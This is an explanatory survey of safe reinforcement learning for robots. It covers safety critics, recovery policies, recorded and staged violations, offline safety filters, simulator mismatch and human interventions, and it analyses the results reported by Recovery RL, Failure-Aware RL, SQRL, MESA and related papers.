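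Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a Mars rover exploring an area of two kilometres by one. The rover had a height map made from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and it measured the ground around it more precisely as it drove. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5, so a crater could trap it permanently. They scored exploration by how much the uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps. Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. When it had to keep a 98% chance of being able to return, it scored 7,680, rising to 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. All three scores were higher than the score without a requirement because a trapped rover learns almost nothing more. When the required chance was 100%, safe exploration was impossible, even with the map.

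Even the right information can be hard to use. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in every case. Their program therefore uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly. In one small example, this condition doubled the estimated probability of failure, so a robot using it may refuse moves that are safe enough.

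### How much does the task require?

The premise that the task needs untried actions is clearest in an extreme case. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that is certain to approach the best possible performance in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent must never stop testing whether some neglected course of action is better. The paper proves that, with probability 1, any given event will eventually either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it no longer has any recognisable chance of destroying itself. The proof assumes that no course of action in the actual environment brings nearly maximal reward for ever.

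A destroyed agent still satisfies this definition of optimality, because the definition compares performance with the best possible from the agent's current position, and a destroyed agent can do no better. The theorem gives no time limit and does not apply to a robot that settles for adequate performance on one task. Designers of such a robot still have to weigh every demand for better performance against the new actions it requires. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

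Help from a mentor weakens the argument considerably but doesn't remove the need for other knowledge. Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step, and that has some probability of causing an irreparable catastrophe whenever it acts alone. The agent also knows that advice for one situation is nearly right for very similar ones. They prove that in the worst case, if the agent asks for help in an ever smaller share of steps as the number of steps grows, it still becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

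The proof divides the situations into many small sections and chooses the correct action in each one independently. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, two possible actions and a million steps, and the agent may ask 1,000 times. It can ask in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, where half of its guesses are wrong. With sections this small, a wrong action need only carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but over about 450,000 wrong steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below 1 in 50,000.

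The result changes if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class has limited complexity by one of two standard measures from learning theory. For one of the measures, they also assume that the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. The agent asks the mentor for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. Over time, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

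This can be slow. For n-dimensional situations, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Leaving out constant factors, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions in one dimension. The positions and velocities of an arm with seven joints make 14 dimensions, which raises the bound to about 790,000, or roughly four questions for every five steps. The actual number could be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

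Other algorithms need no help to guarantee that they satisfy constraints unknown at the start. According to Plaut and colleagues, two such results assume that the agent starts with a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, returns to a starting state at regular intervals, and can observe the safety costs.

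## Do recorded violations solve the problem?

The most direct way around the bootstrapping problem is to record violations before the robot starts to learn. For the milk task, a person could deliberately steer the arm into cartons to record spills for a safety critic to learn from. The robot would then have a usable risk estimate on its first attempt at the task. Making the recordings still causes spills, so the value of the method depends on how many violations it requires and how many it later prevents.

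### How Recovery RL works

Recovery RL begins with a set of recorded steps that must show ways of violating the constraints but need not show the robot succeeding at its task. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using failures left over from other tasks in the same surroundings, or causing failures on purpose, as they did in their own experiments. For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, they repeatedly placed the robot at a random position and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For the simulated block tasks, they used a simple controller to guide the gripper to the target block, then added random noise to the commands once the gripper was close, so that it would often topple something.

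Before the robot attempts the task, the program uses these records to train both the safety critic and the recovery policy, which is meant only to choose actions with a low estimated risk. One version of the recovery policy, called *model-free*, is a neural network that turns a state directly into an action. Training adjusts it until the critic's estimates for its actions are low. The other version, called *model-based*, learns from the records how actions change the state. It predicts the results of many action sequences, between 5 and 15 steps long depending on the task, and picks the sequence with the lowest total risk.

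Only then does the robot start on the task itself. At each step:

1. The task policy, which learns from reward alone, proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the risk of this action.
3. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the robot carries out the proposal. If it is higher, the recovery policy chooses an action instead.
4. The program saves the step for further training and keeps updating the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic.

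The critic estimates the risk for this combined system, in which the recovery policy takes over when necessary. A position close to a wall can therefore have a low risk if the recovery policy reliably steers the robot away, just as the robot that turned back in time was safe two steps from the edge.

### Why save an action the robot did not take?

When the recovery policy takes over, the robot carries out the recovery action instead of the one the task policy proposed. Thananjeyan and colleagues save the proposed action in the task policy's training data, with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced.

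Suppose a gripper stands to the right of a block, and its target is on the left. The task policy proposes moving left, which would knock the block over. The recovery policy moves the gripper right instead, and the reward is low. If the program saved the action actually taken, the task policy would learn that moving right brings a low reward. It would learn nothing about moving left, because no record would contain that action in that position. Its estimate of the reward for moving left could stay high, and it would keep proposing that move. If the program instead saved the proposed action, "left", with the low reward, the estimate for moving left would fall, and the task policy would begin to try other routes.

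This record is wrong about what the motors did, but it is correct about what happens to the task policy, since any attempt to move left from this position sends the gripper to the right. The critic and the recovery policy need the true action, because if their records paired "left" with a safe outcome, they would learn that moving left is harmless.

In the simulated block task, the robot rarely succeeded without this relabelling. But the relabelling teaches the task policy only that moving left is useless, not that doing so would topple the block. This training does little to make the policy safe on its own, so the filter has to keep running after learning has ended.

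The relabelled records also make the method harder to analyse. The critic and the recovery policy both keep learning, so the environment changes while the task policy is learning. The usual theory would apply if both stayed fixed. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

### What the experiments found

The evidence comes mainly from six simulated tasks, with 10 runs per task and method. In four of them, a point-like robot moved around obstacles or through a maze, in one case with only camera images to go by. The other two were the block-pulling task and a harder version in which the gripper also had to avoid a second arm that moved in and out of the workspace. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with a learner that ignored the constraints and with five methods that combine reward and safety in a single policy, among them SQRL. They scored each method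 by

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

counted from the start of online learning. On this measure, Recovery RL did between 2 and 20 times as well as the next best method.

The ratio can give quite different results almost the same score. A run with 20 successes and one violation scores 10.5, and a run with 200 successes and 18 violations scores almost the same. Recovery RL did not have both the most successes and the fewest violations in every task. In the block task with the moving arm, it succeeded less often than the best competitor. Where another method had fewer violations, Recovery RL had more successes. With a model-based recovery policy, it clearly beat the earlier methods in both block tasks, but with a model-free one it did much less well there. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning ahead makes up for some of the critic's errors.

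For the physical test they used a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms. Its cable-driven joints make its movements somewhat imprecise. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as a method that used the same pre-trained critic only as a penalty. The learner that ignored constraints made no progress from the harder of the two starting positions. Recovery RL also did best in another physical task, where an invisible exclusion zone replaced the obstacles. SQRL and the remaining methods were tested only in simulation.

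To find out which parts of the method mattered, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed them one at a time in the simpler block task, again in simulation. Without pre-training on the recorded violations, the results were much worse. When they kept the pre-training but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy online, the results fell much less. The system therefore learned most of what it did about danger from the recordings. The main experiment had supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results, and performance dropped significantly only below 1,000.

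They also measured how often the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. The table gives this share for the tasks with enough violations to estimate it.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze (simulation) | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from camera images (simulation) | 72% | 58% |
| Blocks (simulation) | 95% | 98% |
| Blocks with a moving arm (simulation) | 55% | 27% |
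| Obstacles (physical robot) | 0% | not tested |

If the recovery policy was active when a violation occurred, the critic had detected the danger, but the warning came too late or the response was inadequate. If the task policy was still in control, the critic had rated a harmful action as safe. In most of the simulated tasks, the main weakness was in escaping danger, whereas on the physical robot it was in detecting it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor in tasks where a good recovery policy is hard to learn. In the maze, such a call would have come before most of the violations, but on the surgical robot it would have prevented none of them, because the critic's estimate never crossed the threshold beforehand.

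### Counting the staged violations

The ratio of successes to violations leaves out the violations in the recordings. Thananjeyan and colleagues give their number for each task in the supplement to the paper:

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violating state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 (simulation) | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 (simulation) | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze (simulation) | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
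| Maze from camera images (simulation) | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Blocks (simulation) | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Blocks with a moving arm (simulation) | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Obstacles (physical robot) | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

If each recording stopped at the first contact, as the online episodes do, the surgical robot touched an obstacle 649 times before it began to learn its task. If some recordings continued after contact, there may have been fewer collisions, because one collision can span several of the 649 steps with contact.

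The recordings reduce the total number of violations only if they prevent more violations than they contain. Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the online violations as curves and do not list the totals, but each online episode ends at its first violation, so the recordings can prevent at most one violation per episode. If the 649 steps were separate collisions, the robot would need at least 649 online episodes to make up for them, even if it collided in every episode without recordings and never collided with Recovery RL. For the maze with camera images, the same calculation gives 3,466 episodes.

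Counting the recorded violations also narrows the gap between the methods. Suppose that on the surgical robot both methods succeed 80 times, with 9 violations for Recovery RL and 29 for the penalty method. These invented numbers give scores of 8.1 and 2.7, which match the reported factor of three. Both methods used the same recordings, so adding the 649 recorded violating steps to each method's total lowers the scores to 0.123 and 0.119, a difference of 3%. The experiment shows that Recovery RL makes better use of a given set of recorded violations, but not that making the recordings was worthwhile.

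The recordings can still be worthwhile if the robot reuses them for several tasks. They show where the obstacles are, not how to do a particular task, so the same 649 collisions could serve 20 tasks in the same workspace, an average of about 32 per task. This works only if the recorded collisions resemble the ones that each new task would risk.

A smaller set of recordings may also be enough. In the block task, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation. If the reduced set of 1,000 steps had the same share, it contained about 18, and the method would reduce the total number of violations, including the recorded ones, once it prevented 19. Thananjeyan and colleagues arrived at the 1,000-step set by repeating the simulated training with less and less data. On hardware, a designer would not know how many recordings were needed, and would have to guess or stage violations in small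 batches until the results were good enough.

Finally, a staged violation may do less harm than an accidental one, because somebody is watching and can choose the speed, the place and the object. In the invented example, the recordings let Recovery RL avoid 20 of the 29 violations that the penalty method caused. If a robot without recordings had also caused 29, the 649 staged collisions would be worth it only if each did less than about 3% of the damage of an accidental one. That is plausible for an arm that slowly touches a piece of plastic, but not for one that breaks a vase, since the loss is the same whether or not the collision was staged. Thananjeyan and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, that offline data spares the robot too many *uncontrolled* violations.

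### Failure-Aware RL: starting from a competent policy

In Recovery RL, the task policy starts with little or no training on its task, so it proposes many bad actions. Li and colleagues' Failure-Aware RL starts with a pre-trained task policy. Its task policy, risk estimate and recovery policy have much the same roles as in Recovery RL, but they are trained on three separate kinds of demonstration.

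*Task demonstrations* show the robot doing its job, though imperfectly. *Recovery demonstrations* start close to a failure and show how to get away from it, so the recovery policy can copy a good response instead of working one out from the critic. *Failure demonstrations* contain the violations. In simulation, Li and colleagues produced these by running the pre-trained task policy with added noise, which imitates the exploration that comes later. They collected 20,000 to 200,000 steps per task this way. The recorded failures therefore resemble the ones the robot is likely to cause, whereas driving a robot into the nearest obstacle from random positions also records collisions that wouldn't happen during the task.

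Failure-Aware RL uses a *world model* instead of a safety critic. The world model is a neural network that predicts how the state will change after each action and whether a violation will occur. The program uses it to simulate the task policy's next few actions and adds up the predicted violations, giving later ones less weight. If the sum exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy takes over. The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed during online learning. Li and colleagues say they have too little failure data to keep training the recovery policy.

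Unlike Recovery RL, they save the recovery action that the robot carried out in the task policy's training data, so the task policy can learn to imitate it where it works well. The paper includes a short proof meant to show that replacing risky actions this way speeds up learning. The proof assumes that safe actions are better for the task, on average, than risky ones, which is false when the risky action is a useful shortcut. It also needs the recovery action to be about as useful as the average safe action, which the stated assumptions do not ensure. For example, backing away from a vase is safe but doesn't bring the object any closer to its goal.

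Li and colleagues built four simulated tasks, called FailureBench, to test the method. In two tasks, the arm has to push a puck or kick a ball to a target without sending it out of reach. In the other two, it has to push a fragile object around a wall or push an object past a vase. Over a million steps of online learning, Failure-Aware RL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average than the same learning program without failure avoidance. The table shows how many failures remained with the method and with two variants of it. One variant replaces the world model with a safety critic like that of Recovery RL, and the other uses planning instead of a recovery policy to get out of danger.

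| Simulated task | Failure-Aware RL | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object and wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Object and vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model helped most with the rolling ball, where the critic led to 92% more failures. In the vase task, the results of Failure-Aware RL varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 711) that its lead may be due to chance. The comparison replaced only the critic, so it does not show how the full Recovery RL method would have performed. At the real arm's pace of five actions per second, the robot would still fail about once every four minutes with the ball and once a minute with the fragile object.

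Starting from a competent policy does not help every safe learning method. Li and colleagues gave the same pre-trained policy to three standard methods that build the constraint into the learning objective, and all three largely lost the skill. On the puck task, they ended with average returns between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL.

### The test on a real arm

Li and colleagues recorded demonstrations on the physical Franka arm by remote control. They collected 40 to 80 trajectories per task, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each of the three kinds of demonstration, or 30 to 60 minutes in total. For the failure demonstrations, a person steered the arm into the kinds of failure it would probably cause on its own. The arm then practised for 50 episodes per task. The three tasks were to push an object around a wall, to push an object while a person moved a decorative flower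 into its way, and to kick a ball towards a target on uneven turf.

Li and colleagues report 73.1% fewer failures when their learner used failure avoidance than when it didn't. Their graph of these results counts each step the arm spent in a failure (a state-action pair), so one long failure can count several times. The number of times a person had to step in may therefore have fallen by more or less than 73.1%.

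They also report an average performance gain of 11.3%. The average returns before and after online learning were:

| Physical task | Without failure avoidance | Failure-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|
| Object and wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Ball | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The 11.3% is Failure-Aware RL's average gain over its own starting point. The learner without failure avoidance gained 15.0% by the same calculation, although it started from lower returns. Failure-Aware RL finished ahead in two tasks and slightly behind in the wall task, where the difference is smaller than either result's standard deviation. In these results, avoiding failures did not make the arm noticeably worse at its tasks, but it's hard to conclude that the arm learned faster.

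It is unclear whether the total number of failures fell. Each task had 50 episodes, so the method could have prevented at most 50 failed episodes per task. Li and colleagues do not say how many failures their demonstrations contained. If a third of the 40 to 80 trajectories ended in failure, there were 13 to 27, and the method could have prevented that many in a single training run. If they recorded 40 to 80 trajectories of each kind, there were 40 to 80 failures, possibly more than the method could have prevented. The damage was small either way because the "fragile" object was merely counted as broken when it touched the wall, but recording the same failures with real glass would have meant breaking glasses.

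### Learning from the records alone

The robots in Recovery RL and Failure-Aware RL still explore after pre-training, and some of that exploration leads to failures. A designer can avoid this exploration by training the system only on offline data and deploying it without further learning.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a safety filter this way and test it in simulation. Their method needs a *safety function* ℓ, written down in advance, that is negative in forbidden states and measures the remaining margin everywhere else. For a car avoiding an obstacle, ℓ is the distance to the obstacle's edge. A neural network then learns a value B for each state x:

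B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max B(x′) },

where the maximum covers the next states x′ that the car can reach with its possible actions. B is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it steers as well as possible. If B is negative, the car can no longer avoid a collision. While the car drives, the filter changes each steering command as little as possible to keep B from falling below zero.

The records contain only some of the possible actions, so the program cannot calculate the maximum directly. It estimates it with *expectile regression*, a kind of averaging that gives more weight to high values and does not require predicting the results of unrecorded actions. Suppose half of the recorded drives through a certain position kept a margin of at least 0.2 metres, and the other half hit the obstacle and reached −0.1. The ordinary average is 0.05. With a weight of 0.9 on values above the estimate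 and 0.1 on values below it, the result is 0.17, close to the margin in the better drives.

This works well if different outcomes come from different actions, but it can be dangerously optimistic if they come from chance. Suppose the car always steers the same way at that position and keeps its margin on nine drives out of ten, but slides into the obstacle on the tenth. The same weights still give 0.196, despite the collisions. Tayal and colleagues recognise that lucky outcomes can mislead the learner, so they prefer expectile regression to taking the best recorded value.

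The safety function reduces the need for recorded violations but doesn't remove it. If no recorded drive touches the obstacle, ℓ is never negative in the data, so nothing in training pushes B below zero. B would still get smaller near the obstacle because ℓ does, so a cautious designer could set the filter to keep B above half a metre instead of above zero. The designer couldn't do this with a critic trained only on labels of "violation" and "no violation", because without violations its output is 0 everywhere.

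Tayal and colleagues' method does not itself explore, but in their car test, its data came from exploration in a simulator. They recorded 1,500 five-second drives with random steering at constant speed and an obstacle in the middle of the area. The starting positions covered the whole area evenly, so about 47 of them would have been inside the obstacle. Collecting the same data with a real car would take about two hours of random driving next to something it must not hit.

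A policy that imitated the recorded driving stayed safe in 48.9% of episodes, and adding the learned filter raised this to 98.3%. The filter predicts the effect of a steering command using a model of the car's motion, which was also learned from the records. With the true equations of motion instead, 99.5% of episodes were safe, so errors in the model account for some of the remaining collisions. Tayal and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system safe from one step to the next if B and the predicted motion are both exact. They describe the guarantees of the learned version as empirical.

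A robot can also learn its whole policy from records. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that learns from a mixture of safe and unsafe recordings. FOCAL estimates each action's reward and its *hazard*, which is the worst violation still to come. It gives violating states a value of 25 and all other states a value of −1, and treats an action as safe if its estimated hazard is at most zero. These values imply a tolerance for a violation risk of up to about 3.8%, because an action that leads to a violation with probability p and is otherwise safe has an average hazard of 25p − (1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 1/26.

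FOCAL trains the policy to earn more reward at recorded steps where a violation was still avoidable, and to reduce the hazard at steps where it was not. In both cases the policy has to stay close to the recorded action. When the policy is in use, it generates 16 possible actions, discards those with a hazard above zero and takes the one with the highest expected reward. If none is left, it takes the least hazardous of the 16. The 16 actions become more alike as the robot gets closer to danger, which keeps the policy near its most typical behaviour.

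Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 simulated tasks from a public collection of recordings. A policy that imitated the recordings exceeded the safety limit in all 26, by a factor of up to 19, so the data contained plenty of violations. FOCAL's average cost stayed within the limit in every task, which was true of only one of the seven other methods. The limit is an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode, depending on the task. In ten tasks, FOCAL's average cost was zero to two decimal places. In one of the other tasks, the three training runs differed so much that at least one must have exceeded the limit.

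FOCAL traded some performance for safety. On a scale where 0 is the worst return in the recordings and 1 is the best, it averaged between 0.35 and 0.54 in the three groups of tasks. In two tasks where a car has to press buttons, it met the limit but scored about 0. Part of the reason may be that the best recorded episodes were unsafe.

Without exploration, neither method can learn the result of an action missing from the records. FOCAL avoids such actions by staying close to recorded ones, so it cannot discover a much better way of doing the task. Keswani and colleagues add that too few records near the edge of the safe region can make a policy either too cautious or unsafe, and that their hazard estimate classifies some unsafe actions as safe.

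A system that has stopped learning also repeats its mistakes. If the car's filter misjudges one approach to the obstacle, the car will fail there each time until someone adds the new collisions to the records and retrains the filter. As a next step, Keswani and colleagues suggest limited online learning after the offline training. This could improve the policy's performance, but the robot would be exploring again.

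## Can a robot learn about danger without real harm?

If the robot that will later do the task also has to commit the violations it learns from, it breaks real things. A designer can get similar information by letting the robot make its mistakes where they do little damage, such as in a simulator, or by having a person stop the robot just before a mistake and record what it was about to do.

### Practising where mistakes are cheap

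SQRL lets a robot make its early mistakes where they do little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to walk in a safe place and is later careful elsewhere. The robot first practises an easier task in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulator or a laboratory where the real robot moves slowly while a person watches. During practice, the program trains both a policy and a safety critic. The robot then starts the harder task with the practised policy, and the critic filters its actions from the first step.

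The learning program rewards the policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task, so that practice includes failures. Among the actions that pass the filter, the robot looks for one whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. A small error in that estimate would change whether the action passes, so the action's outcome is especially informative.

### Whose risk should the critic learn?

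Early in training, the policy acts almost at random. Suppose the robot takes a cautious step, then a reckless one, and falls. A critic trained on this record rates the cautious step as dangerous because a fall followed it. Leaving out the reckless behaviour would also remove most of the falls from the data. The critic needs varied, unsafe data, but such data can make it overestimate the danger when it later filters the actions of a more careful policy.

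This effect can be large for the robot that always walks towards an edge. When the robot is n positions from the edge, a step back has a risk of 0.7 to the power n + 2 under SQRL's default discount of 0.7, because the robot then turns round and walks over the edge anyway. At four positions away, this risk is about 0.12, which is above SQRL's default threshold of 0.1. The critic would therefore reject even a step back in the last four positions before the edge.

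Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having the critic estimate the risk of the *filtered* policy, which is the policy after the critic has removed its dangerous actions. On the line, the filter needs to block only the last step over the edge. A robot with this filter never falls, so every other step has a risk of 0. The critic still needs a record of a fall to learn about the last step, but the fall no longer makes the earlier steps look dangerous.

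This solution is circular, because the filter depends on the critic and the critic's training target depends on the filter. At the start of training, the critic rates most actions as dangerous, so the filter would reject many safe actions that the robot needs for its task. In their implementation, Srinivasan and colleagues therefore draw the next action in the training target from the unfiltered policy. They use the filter only when they collect the critic's training data, which comes from recent attempts. The critic still estimates the risk of the unfiltered policy, though mainly in states that the filtered robot reaches, so its risk estimates are higher than those of the critic described in their theory.

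### What the safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the robot uses on the harder task keeps its discounted risk below the threshold. The proof needs four assumptions, which they do not claim to meet in their experiments:

1. The critic gives the true risk of every state and action in the robot's experience.
2. An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
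3. The practice data cover every state and action that the robot meets on the harder task.
4. In every safe state, at least one action can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption excludes small risks that add up, such as a 4% chance of collision at every step. The fourth assumption doesn't hold for the robot that slides over the edge after braking.

The assumption about coverage is hard to meet because the second task is meant to differ from the first. In one experiment, a simulated hand practises turning a cube by 90 degrees and then has to turn it by 135. Unless the cube sometimes turns too far during practice, the data include no examples of it at 120 degrees, so the critic's estimate for that angle is unsupported.

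In the theorem, "cover" means only that an action had some chance of occurring during practice, however small. A policy that adds random noise to its commands might meet this condition for every action. But if an action has a one in ten million chance of occurring at each step, there is a 95% chance that it will not occur in 500,000 steps of practice. The critic would then have to extrapolate its risk from other actions.

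Even complete coverage is not enough if the physics changes, because the critic's true risk is defined using the probabilities of the practice setting. On a more slippery floor, the same action in the same state can end differently, so an estimate that was exact during practice becomes wrong.

### What the simulations found

In Srinivasan and colleagues' simulation of the lava-pit navigation task, the robot fell into a pit in about 1% of cases while it learned. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while a standard learner with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often.

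These rates still amount to many falls. The four-legged robot trained on the faster task for 500,000 steps, and each attempt lasted at most 500 steps, so it made at least 1,000 attempts. If 5% of them ended in a fall, it fell at least 50 times, compared with at least 150 without the critic. A real robot might need repairs after that many falls in either case.

SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the standard learner did better at the task itself. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's weaker performance to excessive caution. The cube task also needed a million steps of practice, or at least 10,000 attempts. On hardware, somebody would have to pick up the cube after each drop, which makes slow practice on a real robot much less attractive.

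### Learning about danger before any task

In SQRL, the robot learns about danger while it practises a related task. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) instead completes this learning before the robot practises any task. In its method, TU-Recovery, a simulated robot first moves at random among obstacles, and the program trains a safety critic on the collisions. The program then trains a recovery policy to keep the critic's estimate low. Finally, the robot receives a task and learns it with the same handover rule as in Recovery RL. The critic stays fixed during this stage, so the robot needs no labels of danger while it learns the task.

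In the simulated navigation task, the robot earned more reward and committed fewer violations with a critic trained on random movement than with one trained on the behaviour of a recovery policy, even though the first critic should have suffered badly from the pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues found that the first critic's risk estimate fell evenly with distance from the obstacle in all directions, while the second critic's estimate was uneven. The first critic's pessimism probably also gave the robot a useful safety margin. The robot could drive around the obstacles in this task, but the same margin might have blocked its way in a narrow passage.

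Handing over control caused a different problem. When an obstacle stood between the robot and its goal, the task policy drove the robot forwards and the recovery policy drove it back. The robot could then get stuck, moving to and fro at the border of the risky area, even after both policies had finished training. Wang and colleagues therefore added an extra reward to the task,

b = α · f(Q) · (a · a_rec).

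Here α sets the size of the reward, and f rises from 0 to 1 as the estimated risk Q increases. The product of the proposed action a and the recovery action a_rec is positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. The task policy therefore learns to steer away from danger without the recovery policy having to take over.

Wang and colleagues switched the recovery policy off after training to see what the task policy had learned. The average cost was 15.8 for a policy trained without any protection, 8.0 with TU-Recovery, and 4.3 and 5.8 with two versions of the extra reward, while the task reward hardly changed. The recovery policy was still necessary during training, because the extra reward alone led to more violations. These comparisons exclude the random robot's collisions, which happened before the task began.

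### When the robot's own behaviour changes

As a robot wears, its joints loosen and its battery loses voltage, so a movement that was safe last month may now end in a fall. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out that the forbidden states remain the same after such a change, but the actions that lead to them may be very different. They train a critic on records from several versions of a robot so that the critic can adapt quickly to a new version.

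The simplest approach would be to fit one critic to all the records together. If danger begins 1 metre from an obstacle for one version and 3 metres for another, that critic may settle on a compromise that suits neither. MESA uses *meta-learning* instead, which means training a network so that it learns a new case quickly. It looks for starting values θ of the network's parameters that minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)).

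Lᵢ is the critic's error on the records from version i. The expression in brackets is what θ becomes after one correction step of size α on those records. The program therefore scores the starting values by the critic's accuracy *after* this step. When the robot changes, a few new records should be enough to adjust the critic.

In five simulated tasks, MESA reduced violations in the new environment by up to half compared with earlier methods. The new records still had to contain violations, as this table shows for each task:

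| Simulated task | Sets of earlier records | Violating steps in each | New steps recorded | Violating steps among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 680 | 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 1,200 | 200 | 36 |
| Balancing a pole | 20 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Two-legged runner, one joint without power | 4 | 14,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Four-legged runner, one joint without power | 3 | 113,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

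The four-legged runner's earlier records contain about 339,000 steps in which its body touched the ground. Many of these steps may show the robot lying on the ground, because recording continued after a violation. Even so, only a simulator, or a large collection of accident records from robots already in use, could supply that many at a reasonable price.

Luo and colleagues also tested MESA with fewer new records for the two-legged runner. With 10,000 steps, or ten episodes, it did almost as well as with 40,000, but with 5,000 or fewer it did clearly worse. If the share of violations stayed the same, those 10,000 steps contained about 600 violations. In the navigation tasks, MESA had little advantage over a critic trained on all the records together, because the changes in the robot hardly affected which actions were safe.

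### How a simulator can hide a danger

If the robot practises in a simulator, a difference between the simulator and the real world can make the critic miss a danger. Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. Its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the floor's friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. If μ is 0.8 in the simulator, the simulated robot needs about 25 centimetres to stop. If dust lowers μ to 0.4 on the real floor, the real robot needs about 51 centimetres.

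At 40 centimetres from the wall, the simulated robot can still stop, so a critic trained on a policy that brakes in time outputs a risk close to 0. The real floor has less grip, so a collision is already unavoidable at that distance, and the critic activates the recovery policy too late to prevent it. If the real floor had more grip than the simulated one, the error would do less harm, because the robot would only brake too early.

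A designer can guard against this by varying the friction during simulated practice. Srinivasan and colleagues varied both the friction and the masses of the four-legged robot's body and legs, and report that it still learned safely in simulation. The critic then estimates the average risk over all the simulated floors, unless its inputs show which floor the robot is on. If half the floors are slippery, the estimated risk at 40 centimetres is about 0.5 before discounting, and the critic gives a warning. If only one floor in twenty is slippery, the estimate is 0.05, which is below a threshold of 0.1, and the robot drives into the wall on the slippery floors.

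Some dangers are missing from the simulator. A simulated Open Ant without cables would never catch its legs in them, however much the designer varied its friction or mass.

A more accurate simulator reduces these errors but takes a lot of work to build. *SLAC* (2025) notes that using a policy trained in simulation directly on a real robot requires detailed models of the robot and the objects, and repeated measurements to match their physical properties. Its method instead learns useful combinations of movements in a less accurate simulator that takes less work to build, then learns the task on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) cites an earlier finding that soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm used in SQRL, performs worse when it moves from a simulator to a real robot.

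Both works are about policies, where a drop in performance is easy to notice, but an error in a risk estimate can go unnoticed until something breaks. The experiments with SQRL, TU-Recovery and MESA were all in simulation, so they don't show how many dangers a critic would miss on a real robot. The robot can correct its critic from experience, but it may not discover a missed danger until it commits a violation.

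### What a person can teach by stepping in

A person who sees a robot arm swinging towards a vase can stop it before anything breaks. The record then contains a state and action labelled "dangerous", although no violation occurred. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems in Real-Time* (2018) uses the term *learning from interventions* for methods in which a human supervisor overrides the robot in this way.

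A safety critic could train directly on these labels, with a cost of 1 for every blocked action. In the example of the line of positions, a supervisor would block the step over the edge, and the critic would learn that the steps leading up to it are also risky, without the robot ever falling.

The critic would then estimate the probability that a person steps in, rather than the probability of damage. The records do not show what would have happened after a blocked action, so there is no way to tell from them whether the person was too cautious. If the person reacts too late, the result is an ordinary violation.

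In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested learning from human interventions on three Atari games. A person watched the learning program for about four and a half hours, blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe as the researchers had defined it, and substituted a safe one. A neural network called the *Blocker* then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person. To avoid missing a catastrophe, the researchers set the network's threshold low, accepting that it might also block safe actions.

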